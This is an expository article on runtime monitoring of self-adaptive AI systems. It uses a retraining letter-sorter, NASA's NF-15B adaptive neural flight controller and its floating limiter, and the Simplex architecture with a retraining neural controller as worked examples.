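# Runtime Monitoring of Self-Adaptive AI Systems

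## What a monitor of a self-adaptive AI system does

A self-adaptive AI system changes its own parameters, structure or behaviour during use, in response to what it observes. A runtime monitor is a separate component that compares the system's behaviour with a standard during operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when it departs from that standard. Engineers need a monitor because the system may change after release, so the results of earlier tests may no longer apply.

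The idea of self-adaptation is older than today's AI. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) gives the classic example of a cloud computing platform that tracks the load from its clients' applications and adds or removes capacity to keep performance steady at the lowest cost. Such a platform only picks settings and doesn't have to learn. Machine learning has since widened the range of things that can change.

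### What can change

Four kinds of change matter here, and each leaves its traces in a different place.

- Weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets. A system that retrains on new data ends up with a different model under the same name. The neural network in NASA's F-15 research aircraft adjusted its weights in flight.
- Memory or prompts. An agent built on a language model can keep its weights fixed and still behave differently next week, because it writes notes and reads them back later.
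- Tools or structure. An agent may write itself a new tool, or rearrange the steps and the division of labour by which it works.
- The choice among fixed configurations. Designers prepare the options and the system selects one, as the cloud platform does.

The first three come from recent work on language-model agents. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, divide an agent into model, context, tools and architecture, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses nearly the same division. Gao and colleagues add that the change must last, so an agent that follows an instruction once and then behaves as before has not adapted. They write each step of adaptation as Π′ = f(Π, τ, r), where the new system Π′ depends on the old system Π, the record τ of what it did, and the feedback r it received. After a few hundred steps,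 the running system depends on its whole history of use, so two copies of the same release can come to behave differently in different offices.

A monitor's task is easiest when the system switches among fixed configurations. Weyns and Iftikhar assume a limited, though possibly large, list of configurations, so their software can estimate at runtime how well each one would meet the goals before it switches. There is no such list for the weights a neural network might reach.

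### Why a test at release goes out of date

Suppose an insurance office uses a program to sort incoming letters into urgent and routine, and requires that it get no more than 5% of them wrong. Before release, testers try it on 1,000 letters, 100 of them urgent. The program marks 20 urgent letters as routine and 20 routine letters as urgent. It passes, because 40 errors in 1,000 letters is 4%.

The program then retrains every night on the clerks' corrections. The clerks open the urgent pile first and send back whatever does not belong there. The routine pile waits for weeks, so they rarely correct an urgent letter that landed in it. Almost all the corrections therefore change "urgent" to "routine", and the program marks fewer and fewer letters urgent. A month later, on 1,000 letters of the same kind, it misses 70 of the 100 urgent ones and wrongly marks only 5 routine ones as urgent, for a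 total of 75 errors, or 7.5%. The testers' figure of 4% is still correct for the version they examined, but the office no longer runs that version.

A *label* is the correct answer for an input, here whether a letter really was urgent. In operation, labels often arrive late or never. *Risk* is the expected loss of a model on the data it currently receives. In the office example, it is the error rate, which rose from 4% to 7.5%. Engineers cannot compute risk directly without labels, so they use a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure in place of one they cannot. The number of corrections is a bad proxy because it fell from 20 to 5 per 1,000 letters while the program got worse.

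*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs (data drift) or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs (concept drift). These terms follow *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025). Customers sending photographs instead of letters would be data drift, while a new law that made a routine kind of complaint urgent would cause concept drift. Naveed and colleagues report that engineers use shifts in a model's inputs and predictions as proxies for performance when labels are missing. When a system adapts, its behavior can change without any shift in its inputs. The letters in the example did not change, so a detector of data drift would have raised no alarm all month. A count of the program's outputs would have shown a change, since letters marked urgent fell from 100 per 1,000 to 35, but that count alone cannot show whether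 the program or the mail changed.

In this case, the office could catch the decline by repeating the release test every night. Once the mail changes too, however, the old test letters no longer represent it. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real setting, and suggested running a new component beside an older, trusted one in the field.

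Performance assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system still meets its requirements, must therefore continue for as long as the system runs. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) describe how people and the system together keep producing new evidence throughout the system's lifetime. A monitor supplies part of that evidence. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how engineers validate AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring specify a local safeguard without connecting it to requirements, simulation or audit.

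### The feedback loop and the monitor outside it

Much self-adaptive software follows a loop that Kephart and Chess, then at IBM, described in 2003. Engineers call it MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. On the cloud platform, each pass starts with sensors measuring how busy the servers are. The monitoring step collects the readings and checks them against a threshold. *An Investigation of the Monitoring Activity in Self Adaptive Systems* (Abuseta, 2016) gives a processor load above 50% as an example. If a reading exceeds the threshold, the analysis step decides whether to make a change. The planning step works out the change, such as adding two servers, and the execution step carries it out. All four steps share a store of knowledge that holds past readings, the goals and a model of the system.

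The word "monitor" has two senses, and confusing them causes trouble. The monitoring step inside the loop supplies the readings the system uses to adapt. A separate monitor watches the whole loop, including that step. In the insurance office, the loop is the nightly retraining, and its monitoring step counts corrections. The count is accurate, but adapting to it makes the program worse. An outside monitor could have a clerk read 200 letters a week, drawn at random from the routine pile. The clerk would find about 4 urgent letters in the sample at release and 14 or 15 a month later.

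Weyns and Iftikhar observe that researchers often ignore whether the loop itself works, for instance whether the execution step ever carries out the plan it receives. They verify models of the loop before deployment and then run those same models directly. This covers the loop's logic, but they acknowledge that its choices are still only as good as the models of the world it relies on. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) adds checks to every step and a test after each adaptation of whether the system is still in a safe state. These checks are useful, but they tend to share the loop's sensors and store of knowledge, so a fault there can cause errors in both the loop and its checks. Kephart and Chess had already allowed for components that monitor themselves and for special "sentinel" components that monitor others and issue alerts.

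### Onnes's framework: system, prescription, monitor, flag

In *Monitoring AI systems*, Annet Onnes (2022) describes the parts of an outside monitor. The AI system contains a model of some real process and produces outputs, such as treatment recommendations. People write a *prescription*, an explicit statement of how the AI system should behave where they use it. The monitoring system receives the AI system's inputs and outputs, compares them with the prescription, and raises a *flag* when an output departs from it.

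Onnes gives the example of a system trained on data from several hospitals. One hospital's local protocol may call for a different treatment, so a recommendation that is accurate in general can be wrong there. She reserves the term *intended behaviour* for output that is both accurate by the AI system's own model and in line with the prescription. In her account, people decide what counts as good, and monitoring is "a technical operation devoid of assigning value".

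Onnes argues against having the monitor learn good behaviour from data, as a bank's fraud detector learns normal card use, because this would produce a second model of the process that the AI system already models. In the insurance office, a second program trained on the same corrections would also learn to mark too few letters urgent, so both would make the same mistakes. The argument is strongest where the data lack what people care about, such as a hospital's protocol or the fairness of a loan. A second model that learned from other data, or a copy of the system frozen at release, can still expose a change in the learner, although a disagreement between the two does not show which of them is wrong.

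In *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023) turned the prescription into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached, which experts can build by hand. For an input i and an output o, the network gives the probability of o in the current context without the input, Pr(o), and with it, Pr(o | i). Their measure of conflict is the logarithm of Pr(o) / Pr(o | i). With a threshold of zero, the monitor flags every output that the input makes less likely.

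That rule turned out to work poorly. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and the input lowers the probability of one from 90% to 70%. The monitor flags that diagnosis even though it is still by far the most likely. If the input raises another from 5% to 15%, the monitor lets it pass. *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (2023), by the same researchers, proposed a threshold that changes with the context, which reduces to flagging the output when Pr(o | i) is below 1/r, where r is the number of possible outputs. With four diagnoses the threshold is 25%, so the monitor would let the 70% diagnosis pass and flag the 15% one.

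One experiment tested the rules on a network that experts at a London children's hospital helped build for diagnosing heart disease in babies. The simulated AI system was the same network without its information on age and on lack of oxygen at birth. Out of 240 cases, an older conflict measure flagged 28, the new measure with a threshold of zero flagged 12, and the moving threshold flagged 5. Only one case was flagged by all three. The results show that the choice of rule matters a great deal, but they don't show which rule is best, because the experiment had no correct answers to compare with.

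Onnes and colleagues stress that such a network checks whether outputs follow norms and does not measure performance. The office's limit of 5% errors is a different sort of standard because no single letter can violate it, so a monitor has to estimate the error rate over many letters.

Most of this assumes that training happened once, before release. Onnes calls a system a learning system if the same input can give a different output on another occasion. Its outputs then feed back into training, which has to run nearly as often as the system answers. What the monitor's designers knew about the model at the start goes out of date. The monitor can still compare each output with a prescription, because this requires no knowledge of the model's internals. A monitor that keeps updating its picture of normal behaviour from the system's own outputs is less reliable, since it can come to treat the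 system's errors as normal. People also change the prescriptions. *Monitoring and constraining adaptive systems*, the Utrecht University project behind Onnes's work, gives new laws and stricter safety rules as reasons, and calls for constraints that people can read and revise.

### False alarms, misses and delay

A monitor also makes mistakes. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised while the system still meets its requirement. A *miss* is a violation for which the monitor raises no alarm. *Detection delay* is the time between a violation and the alarm.

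The clerk's weekly sample of 200 letters shows how reducing false alarms can increase misses. If the office sounds the alarm at 6 or more urgent letters in the sample, chance alone will set it off in about 29 weeks out of 100 while the program performs as it did at release. Once the program has reached its later, worse state, fewer than 1 week in 100 would pass without an alarm. Raising the limit to 10 letters cuts false alarms to one or two weeks in 100, but the monitor then misses the worse state in about 8 weeks in 100. A larger sample would improve both figures but take more of the clerk's time. Waiting for several bad weeks in a row before sounding the alarm would reduce false alarms but delay detection. Where to set the limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Testers also use false alarms, misses and delay to score monitors.

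### Four questions to ask of any monitor

Monitors for aircraft, medical software and language-model agents have little machinery in common. Four questions make them comparable.

1. What does the monitor observe? It may have only inputs and outputs, or also weights, memory, sensor readings and late labels. Observation costs something: Abuseta notes that a full monitoring infrastructure can be as expensive as the application it monitors.
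2. What does it compare this with? The standard may be a written prescription, a limit on the error rate, a frozen earlier version or a physical model.
3. Into which classes does it sort behaviour? Many monitors have two, acceptable and not. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, sorts trials into four: safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure. A monitor that checked only whether the robot finished its task would pass every unsafe success.
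4. What may it do? The table gives six possibilities, as they would look in the insurance office.

| Action | In the insurance office |
|---|---|
| Log | The monitor stores the weekly count and interrupts nobody. |
| Alarm | A supervisor receives a warning. |
| Block | The monitor holds back a doubtful decision, and a clerk reads the letter. |
| Switch | A simple keyword rule, the *fallback*, takes over the sorting. |
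| Roll back | The office restores the weights from an earlier week. |
| Stop adaptation | The program goes on sorting, but the nightly retraining ends. |

The office needs both of the last two actions. If it only stops the retraining, it keeps a program that misses 70 of every 100 urgent letters, and restoring the old weights without stopping the retraining lets the same one-sided corrections start pushing them in the same direction that night. After doing both, the office needs a better source of corrections.

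The most drastic action is not always the safest. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop may suit a robot arm bolted to the floor but endanger people near a robot that has to balance. It also requires detection and response together to take less time than the hazard takes to become irreversible. In an office that takes days, while in an aircraft it may take a fraction of a second.

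## A flight controller that learned in the air: NASA's F-15

Engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California tested whether a neural network could keep a damaged aircraft flyable by changing its own weights in flight. Their Intelligent Flight Control System flew on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with small extra wings, called canards, ahead of the main wing. Software simulated damage by freezing one of the two stabilators (the tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control) or by changing how the canards moved.

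The network gained control in stages. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes flights in the summer of 2003 during which the aircraft recorded a first learning network's estimates and sent them to the ground, but the controller did not use them. The controller's stored aerodynamic data described square engine nozzles, although the aircraft now had round ones, and the engineers left the mistake in to see whether the learning software would find it. The software's estimate of how the angle of attack affects pitching differed from the stored value by more than 50%. When the engineers put the new pitch estimates into their simulator, it matched the flight data more closely.

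In early 2006 they began flying a second design, Generation 2, whose network did move the control surfaces. A revised version, Generation 2a, followed.

### How the network changed its weights

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a controller with four parts. Suppose the pilot pulls back on the stick.

1. A reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond, as a rate of rotation and an acceleration.
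2. Dynamic inversion runs a simplified model of the aircraft backwards. It starts from the acceleration wanted and works out how far each control surface must move.
3. An error-correcting controller compares the aircraft's real rotation with the reference. It adds a correction based on the present error, the accumulated error and the speed at which the error is changing.
4. The neural network adds a further correction, which it learns from the errors that remain.

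When a stabilator jams, the simplified model in the second part becomes wrong. The error-correcting controller can make up for some of this, and the network is meant to learn the rest.

The network itself is small. There is one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and each multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In symbols, the correction is U = WᵀB, where B is the list of inputs and W the list of weights. The weights change according to

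dW/dt = −G (Z B + L |Z| W).

Z is the learning signal, which the software computes from the tracking error. The term Z B changes a weight fastest when the error and that weight's input are both large, and the minus sign makes the change oppose the error. G sets the speed of learning. The last term, L|Z|W, limits the growth of the weights by pulling each one towards zero, more strongly when the weight is large. If the input stays constant and the error never changes sign, a weight stops growing once its size reaches B/L. When the error is zero, both terms are zero and the weight does not change.

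The software repeated this update 80 times a second. Engineers set fixed limits on the weights and added a *dead zone* that kept small errors out of the learning rule, so that the network would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. For Generation 2, they flew a healthy aircraft in the simulator and set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw.

### A limit on acceleration acts too late

The F-15's normal flight computers have four redundant channels. The learning network ran on a single research processor with no backup, which kept the project simple but meant that one fault could corrupt the command. Larson and colleagues' worst case was a *hardover*, an erroneous command that moves a control surface rapidly and holds it there. The pilot required that disengaging the network never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight, where 1 g is the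 normal pull of gravity.

The first monitor, called Pick-a-Limit, ran on the flight computers and compared measurements such as angle of attack, roll rate and acceleration with fixed limits. If any measurement went outside its limits, the computers disengaged the network and returned to the conventional control laws. Before the research flights, engineers tested this monitor with a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft was already rotating and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. The engineers judged both responses unacceptable.

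Lowering the limit would not have easily solved the problem. A bad command affects acceleration only after the control surface has moved and the aircraft has responded, so the monitor detects it late. Even on a healthy aircraft, ordinary hard manoeuvres produce several g and would exceed a limit low enough to allow for that delay.

### The floating limiter

The replacement watched the network's command before it reached the control surfaces. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, set out the method, which they developed at West Virginia University. The limiter places a window around the command. At each time step the upper edge takes the smaller of two values:

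- the present command plus a fixed margin Δ
- the previous upper edge plus the most it may drift in one step.

The lower edge works the same way in the other direction, so the window follows the command slowly. Inside the window, the command can change at any rate. If it reaches an edge, the limiter holds it there and starts a counter. If the command is still at the edge when the counter runs out, the flight computers disengage the network.

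The settings that Larson and colleagues give for pitch show how quickly this happens. The network's command is an angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared. The margin is 52, the initial drift is 1 per second, and the counter runs for a tenth of a second. Suppose a fault makes the command jump from zero to 200. The limiter lets through only 52 and signals the network to stop learning, so that the weights do not adapt to an aircraft that is no longer receiving the full command. Over the next tenth of a second the edge rises by only about 0.1, and then the conventional control laws take over.

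With this limiter, the same kind of hardover produced a peak of about 2.3 g. The limiter worked better than the threshold mainly because it acted on the cause and began intervening without waiting for a decision. Holding the command at the edge of the window does little harm if the alarm is false, so the limiter can do it immediately and save disengagement, which is more disruptive, for problems that persist. The pilot also keeps the full range of the control surfaces, because the limiter allows a large command if the window has had time to follow it.

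After a simulated failure, the pitch window could drift by as much as 90 per second, so a faulty command that rose more slowly than this would never reach the window's edge. The limiter therefore also has a fixed outer range, 300 in pitch, and disengages the network if the command leaves that range, however gradually.

The engineers checked the limiter against a computer model of airframe loads. They simulated each test manoeuvre many times, inserting a hardover half a second later on each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case with disturbed canards, the limiter cut the aircraft's peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g, and loads on the forward fuselage from over 200% of the design limit to well below 80%. If a simulated hardover pushed any part of the airframe above 80% of its design limit, the team did not fly that test condition unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs brought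 the load down. This is good evidence about hardovers, although it depends on the simulator and the load model.

The limiter also raised false alarms. In a few simulations of the largest failures, it disengaged the network within a few time steps of engagement or in the middle of a manoeuvre. The engineers needed a tight window while the aircraft was healthy and a looser one when the network had to compensate for a failure, so they gave the limiter one setting for before the simulated failure, one for the three seconds after it, and one for the rest of the flight. This solution relied on knowing in advance when the failure would happen and what kind it would be. Both were known in the tests because the pilot selected the failure from a menu, but neither would be known before a real accident.

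Napolitano and colleagues first designed a more ambitious monitor that classified the situation as green, yellow or red. Yellow cancelled the simulated failure but kept the research controller running, while red returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws. They considered 36 signals, including tracking errors, network outputs and sums of weights, and found none redundant, since any of them could be the first to detect a problem. In one simulated failure the network's output triggered the alarm but the sum of its weights did not, and in another the reverse happened. They still cut the list to six signals, because NASA needed a monitor simple enough to validate. Tighter settings could recover some of the lost detection speed, but with more false alarms.

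### Flights with a destabilised aircraft

The network helped most when the canards made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Normally the canards turn with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft roughly neutral. Engineers multiplied this movement by a negative number, and the more negative the number, the closer the aircraft came to instability. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth, 2008) reports two stability margins, measured with and without adaptation. The gain margin here is how many decibels the strength of the control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how many degrees of extra lag the loop could tolerate.

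| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |

At −1.50, a drop of about 18% in the loop's strength would have made the aircraft unstable without adaptation. With adaptation, it would have taken a drop of about 44%. Adaptation made almost no difference to the mildest failure, which the ordinary controller could already handle.

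Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant to calculate these margins, so he used their average over the test manoeuvre. In flight, the weights kept changing, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a test at −1.50 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit and the loop became even stronger. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but it had less margin at high frequencies and showed signs of a resonance. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually have made the airframe vibrate.

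Nothing in the learning rule would have prevented this. The network received tracking error but no measurement of stability margin, so it would have responded only once oscillations had begun. Tracking error was a proxy, and like the count of corrections in the insurance office, it could improve while something important got worse. Bosworth recommends feeding a measurement of the margin into the adaptation. A separate monitor of the margin would be another remedy, but it would have to measure the margin in ordinary flight, whereas Bosworth's figures came from special manoeuvres by the pilot and later analysis.

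### Flights with a frozen stabilator

Adaptation did worse when the left stabilator froze. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitch and a strong roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports Cooper-Harper ratings (lower is better) from two pilots who flew in close formation with another aircraft. For precise tracking with the stabilator frozen in its neutral position, Pilot B gave a 4 without adaptation. With adaptation, he gave a 4 for pitch and a 7 for sideways control, because the aircraft began to rock from side to side. Pilot A did not encounter this rocking, and his ratings stayed the same or improved slightly.

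Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation*. The pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it to one weight in the pitch network, which had grown large enough to distort the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have compensated. When they increased that weight in a model of the aircraft, the roll response returned to normal. In flight the weight hardly changed, because every roll error during the tracking task stayed within the dead zone, even while the aircraft was rocking. Engineers had added the dead zone to prevent needless learning.

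The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A rated precise tracking a 5 on his first attempt with the frozen stabilator, before the network had flown with that failure, and a 3 on a later date. He and his colleague had learned, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally. This left less for the network to improve, and it may have affected the network's weights by linking pitch and roll in the data.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009) found a deeper fault in Generation 2. One of the network's inputs was the output of the error-correcting controller, which depends on the same error as the learning signal. This input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction only. Commands also took four or five time steps, around 50 to 60 milliseconds, to pass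 between the research processor and the flight computer. That delay created errors that learning could not remove. The weight grew in response and the aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

Generation 2a removed that input, slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, made the weights decay over time, and replaced the many separate dead zones with one for each axis. With the stabilator frozen in its neutral position, the largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with Generation 2, and 7 with Generation 2a. The average pilot ratings for precise tracking were 4 without adaptation, 5 with Generation 2, and 3 with Generation 2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would take more data, but on both measures Generation 2a did best and Generation 2 did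 no better than no adaptation.

The floating limiter could do little about the rocking. A pitch command could swing between +25 and −25 indefinitely and still fit inside a window with a margin of 52. Larson and colleagues designed the window this way because they reasoned that a command that keeps reversing does not push in any one direction long enough to cause trouble. That is true for structural loads but not for handling, and the pilots' comments and ratings revealed the oscillation.

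### What the stability proof assures

Both generations came with a mathematical proof of stability, using a method introduced by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Such a proof relies on a single quantity, similar to energy, that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the equations imply that this quantity can never increase, the system cannot move far from where it started. A weaker version shows only that the quantity must fall whenever it becomes too large. Burken et al. and Larson et al. describe the result for the F-15 as a guarantee that the tracking error and the network's weights remain bounded.

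As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the learning rule cannot drive the error or the weights to ever larger values, which rules out one serious failure. But a bounded error can still be large, and an aircraft that rocks from side to side by the same amount forever satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also does not require the weights to settle, and in Bosworth's flights some of them did not. It covers only the equations, so it does not protect against delays they leave out or a processor fault that sends out a full command. The engineers therefore still needed the limiter, the weight limits and the test pilots.

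### Monitors that ran only in simulation

During the flights, researchers at West Virginia University and NASA's Ames Research Center built monitors for the learning itself and tested them on simulations of the F-15. Most of the West Virginia work concerned the first-generation network, which built a map of its data by placing and moving points.

One monitor checked the network's inputs. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues used support vector data description, a method that needs only examples of normal flight. It finds the smallest sphere that contains the normal data, with centre a and radius R, and treats a new point z as novel if its squared distance from the centre, ‖z − a‖², is greater than R². Real flight data rarely form a ball, so the method measures distance with a function that lets the boundary bend around them. The researchers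 drew the boundary from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight, then simulated a stuck stabilator and the loss of half an aileron, a control surface on the wing. Novelty rose after each failure, and rose more after the aileron failure, which was more severe.

Novelty alone is a poor reason to intervene, because a failure that the network has to learn and a burst of sensor noise that it should ignore are both novel. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, separated the two by how far the data departed from normal and for how long. Their filter kept brief disturbances away from the network and let persistent changes through. Because waiting delays detection, they wanted some monitors to react immediately and others to work from a longer record. A safe manoeuvre missing from the normal data would still look novel.

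A second monitor tracked the network's learning during operation. Liu and colleagues calculated versions of the energy-like quantity from Lyapunov's theory, using the distances between the network's map and the incoming data. Four such measures stayed fairly flat in normal flight and spiked when a failure began. They returned close to zero within about 50 readings, or two and a half seconds, after the stabilator failure, but took longer after the aileron failure. A pilot could use these measures to tell when the network's output was still provisional. They show only how well the network has fitted its data, so a return to zero does not establish that the aircraft is safe to fly.

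These measures suited a network that learned from one new reading at a time. For a network that trained on a stored batch, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* proposed a *validity index*, a confidence value for each output. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, found that the index revealed poor fits in regions where the network had seen little data or had not learned enough. Liu also reduced the novelty detector's computation enough for it to run in real time.

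Gupta and Schumann (2004), in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, used a Bayesian method to put error bars on the network's output. The method uses the training history and current weights to calculate a band that should contain the correct value with 95% probability, assuming normally distributed errors. In a simulation of a healthy aircraft, the band widened briefly after a pilot command and then narrowed. With a stuck control surface, it was much wider. In a third run, close to the limit of stability, the output oscillated widely and the band became very wide. Three runs are too few to establish that the band contains the correct value 95% of the time. That would require comparing many bands with the correct values. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, in *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*,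 planned to use such bands to give pilots in-flight estimates of how well the aircraft would handle.

### Combining several monitors into one number

A pilot with a damaged aircraft has no time to study four graphs, so the West Virginia group also used simulator data to try two ways of merging the outputs of several monitors into one measure of confidence. The first used fuzzy rules, which let a condition such as "high" be partly true. The second used Dempster-Shafer theory, which uses each monitor's output to divide belief among "stable", "unstable" and "undecided".

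The group used a variant called Murphy's rule, which averages the monitors' beliefs and then combines the average with itself. Suppose one monitor gives 60% to stable, 10% to unstable and 30% to undecided, and a second gives 20%, 60% and 20%. The averages are 40%, 35% and 25%. Combining this average with itself strengthens the beliefs that agree and discards the contradictory part, which leaves about 50% for stable, 41% for unstable and 9% for undecided.

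Averaging prevents one faulty monitor from dominating the result, but it also allows a single correct monitor to be overridden by the others. This is a risk because Napolitano and colleagues had found that any single signal might be the first to detect a failure. In the example, a pilot who saw only "50% stable" would not know that one of the two monitors pointed clearly towards instability. Combining evidence this way also works best when the sources are independent. Measures calculated from the same network and sensors are not independent, so their agreement can make the final number look more certain than it is.

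## Switching to a trusted controller while the learner retrains

The F-15's floating limiter kept the learning network's command within a range that engineers had tuned to the failures they expected. In a three-part design called *Simplex*, engineers instead calculate when to intervene from the states a trusted controller can still recover from. Researchers proposed Simplex in the 1990s for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment and upgrading controllers while the equipment ran, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts.

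- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have shown that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time. It is the fallback.
- The decision module is the monitor. It chooses which controller drives.

Engineers call this general arrangement *runtime assurance*. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that the backup should work differently from the main controller because copies of a learned component tend to share its design faults.

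*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network that retrains during operation as the advanced controller. Its safety argument relies on a set of states R, the *recoverable region*. R contains no unsafe state, and if the baseline controller acts when the system is in R, the next state is also in R. The baseline can therefore keep the system safe indefinitely from any state in R.

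Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the system is in state s and receives command a. The decision module switches to the baseline whenever the network proposes a command for which

f(s, a) ∉ R.

The decision module allows the network's command only if it leads to another state in R, so the system stays in R whichever controller is active and whatever the network's weights are. The module can check where a command leads by simulating one step ahead. If the system's response is uncertain, the module can calculate every possible next state and switch to the trusted controller if any of them lies outside R.

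### A braking rover

Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. The baseline brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives on. It must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the designers add 0.01 m for anything that protrudes between two sensor beams. At speed v, with the nearest obstacle at distance d, a state is outside the recoverable region if

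d < 0.2 + 0.01 + v² / (2 × 1.6).

At full speed the braking distance is 0.20 m, so the limit is 0.41 m. At half speed it is 0.26 m.

Suppose the rover drives straight at an obstacle at full speed and its sensors read 0.50 m. The decision module checks a command every tenth of a second, during which the rover covers 0.08 m. The next reading would be 0.42 m, so the module allows the command. One step later, driving on would bring the rover to 0.34 m, so the baseline takes over at 0.42 m and stops the rover 0.22 m from the obstacle.

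This calculation assumes that the brakes act immediately. With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, the rover would cover another 0.24 m at full speed. That would leave 0.18 m for a stop that takes 0.20 m, so the rover would hit the obstacle. The designers would have to add the speed times the delay to the limit, which raises it to 0.65 m at full speed. A more thorough monitor can increase the delay because its checks take longer. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) gives the example of a monitor that checks whether a car can cross a junction within two seconds, but the traffic light turns red before the answer arrives.

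The example also shows that a safe state may not be recoverable. A rover moving at full speed 0.3 m from an obstacle has not yet broken any rule, but it can no longer stop in time. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing safe states with recoverable ones a common error in applied runtime assurance and explains that a monitor acts too late if it waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set.

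If engineers can certify only a small recoverable region, the baseline takes over often and the learner has little chance to be useful. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several trusted controllers and work out their safe regions during operation, for its current conditions. The robot can then switch between trusted controllers to recover, so the learned controller gets a larger region to work in.

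### Retraining from overruled commands

In the original Simplex design, an advanced controller that made an unrecoverable move stayed off until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues retrain the controller, a neural network, while it is off. The network keeps receiving the state of the system and proposing commands, but the baseline controller runs the system. Software simulates one step for each proposal and scores it. For the rover, a proposal that would trigger the switch scores −20,000 and one that reaches the target scores +10,000. Any other proposal loses 1 point plus 20 points for every metre left between the rover and the target. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights towards commands that earn more points over time.

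The learner's weights change only while the baseline is in control. New examples gradually replace old ones in a pool of up to a million examples kept from the original training. Phan and colleagues found that this made learning more stable.

The rover's network gets control back when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This is the 0.41 m limit plus the 0.40 m that the rover can cover in five steps, and the extra distance keeps control from switching back and forth. In two other case studies, the decision module simulated the retrained network for ten steps and returned control only if no command in that time would trigger the switch. A poor hand-back rule reduces performance but not safety, because the decision module still checks every command afterwards.

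The penalty for rejected commands was essential. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart. In one version, the software replaced each unrecoverable command with the baseline's and trained the network on the replacement, so the network got no evidence that its own command was a mistake. After a million training steps, it still produced an unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs. In the other version, the network trained on its own rejected command and the penalty, and it produced no unrecoverable commands in any of the 1,000 runs.

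*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless recommends retraining on the baseline's commands, because this is more efficient and needs no simulator. The pole experiment is evidence against that choice, although it trained a network from scratch rather than retraining one that already worked.

The table shows how often the baseline took over during operation, and how the network performed alone before and after retraining. Each network drove the same 1,000 test runs both times.

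| Case study | Runs in which the baseline stepped in | Test runs with an unrecoverable command, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 456 of 10,000 | 100 | 8 |
| Pole on a cart | 28 of 2,000 | 976 | 0 |
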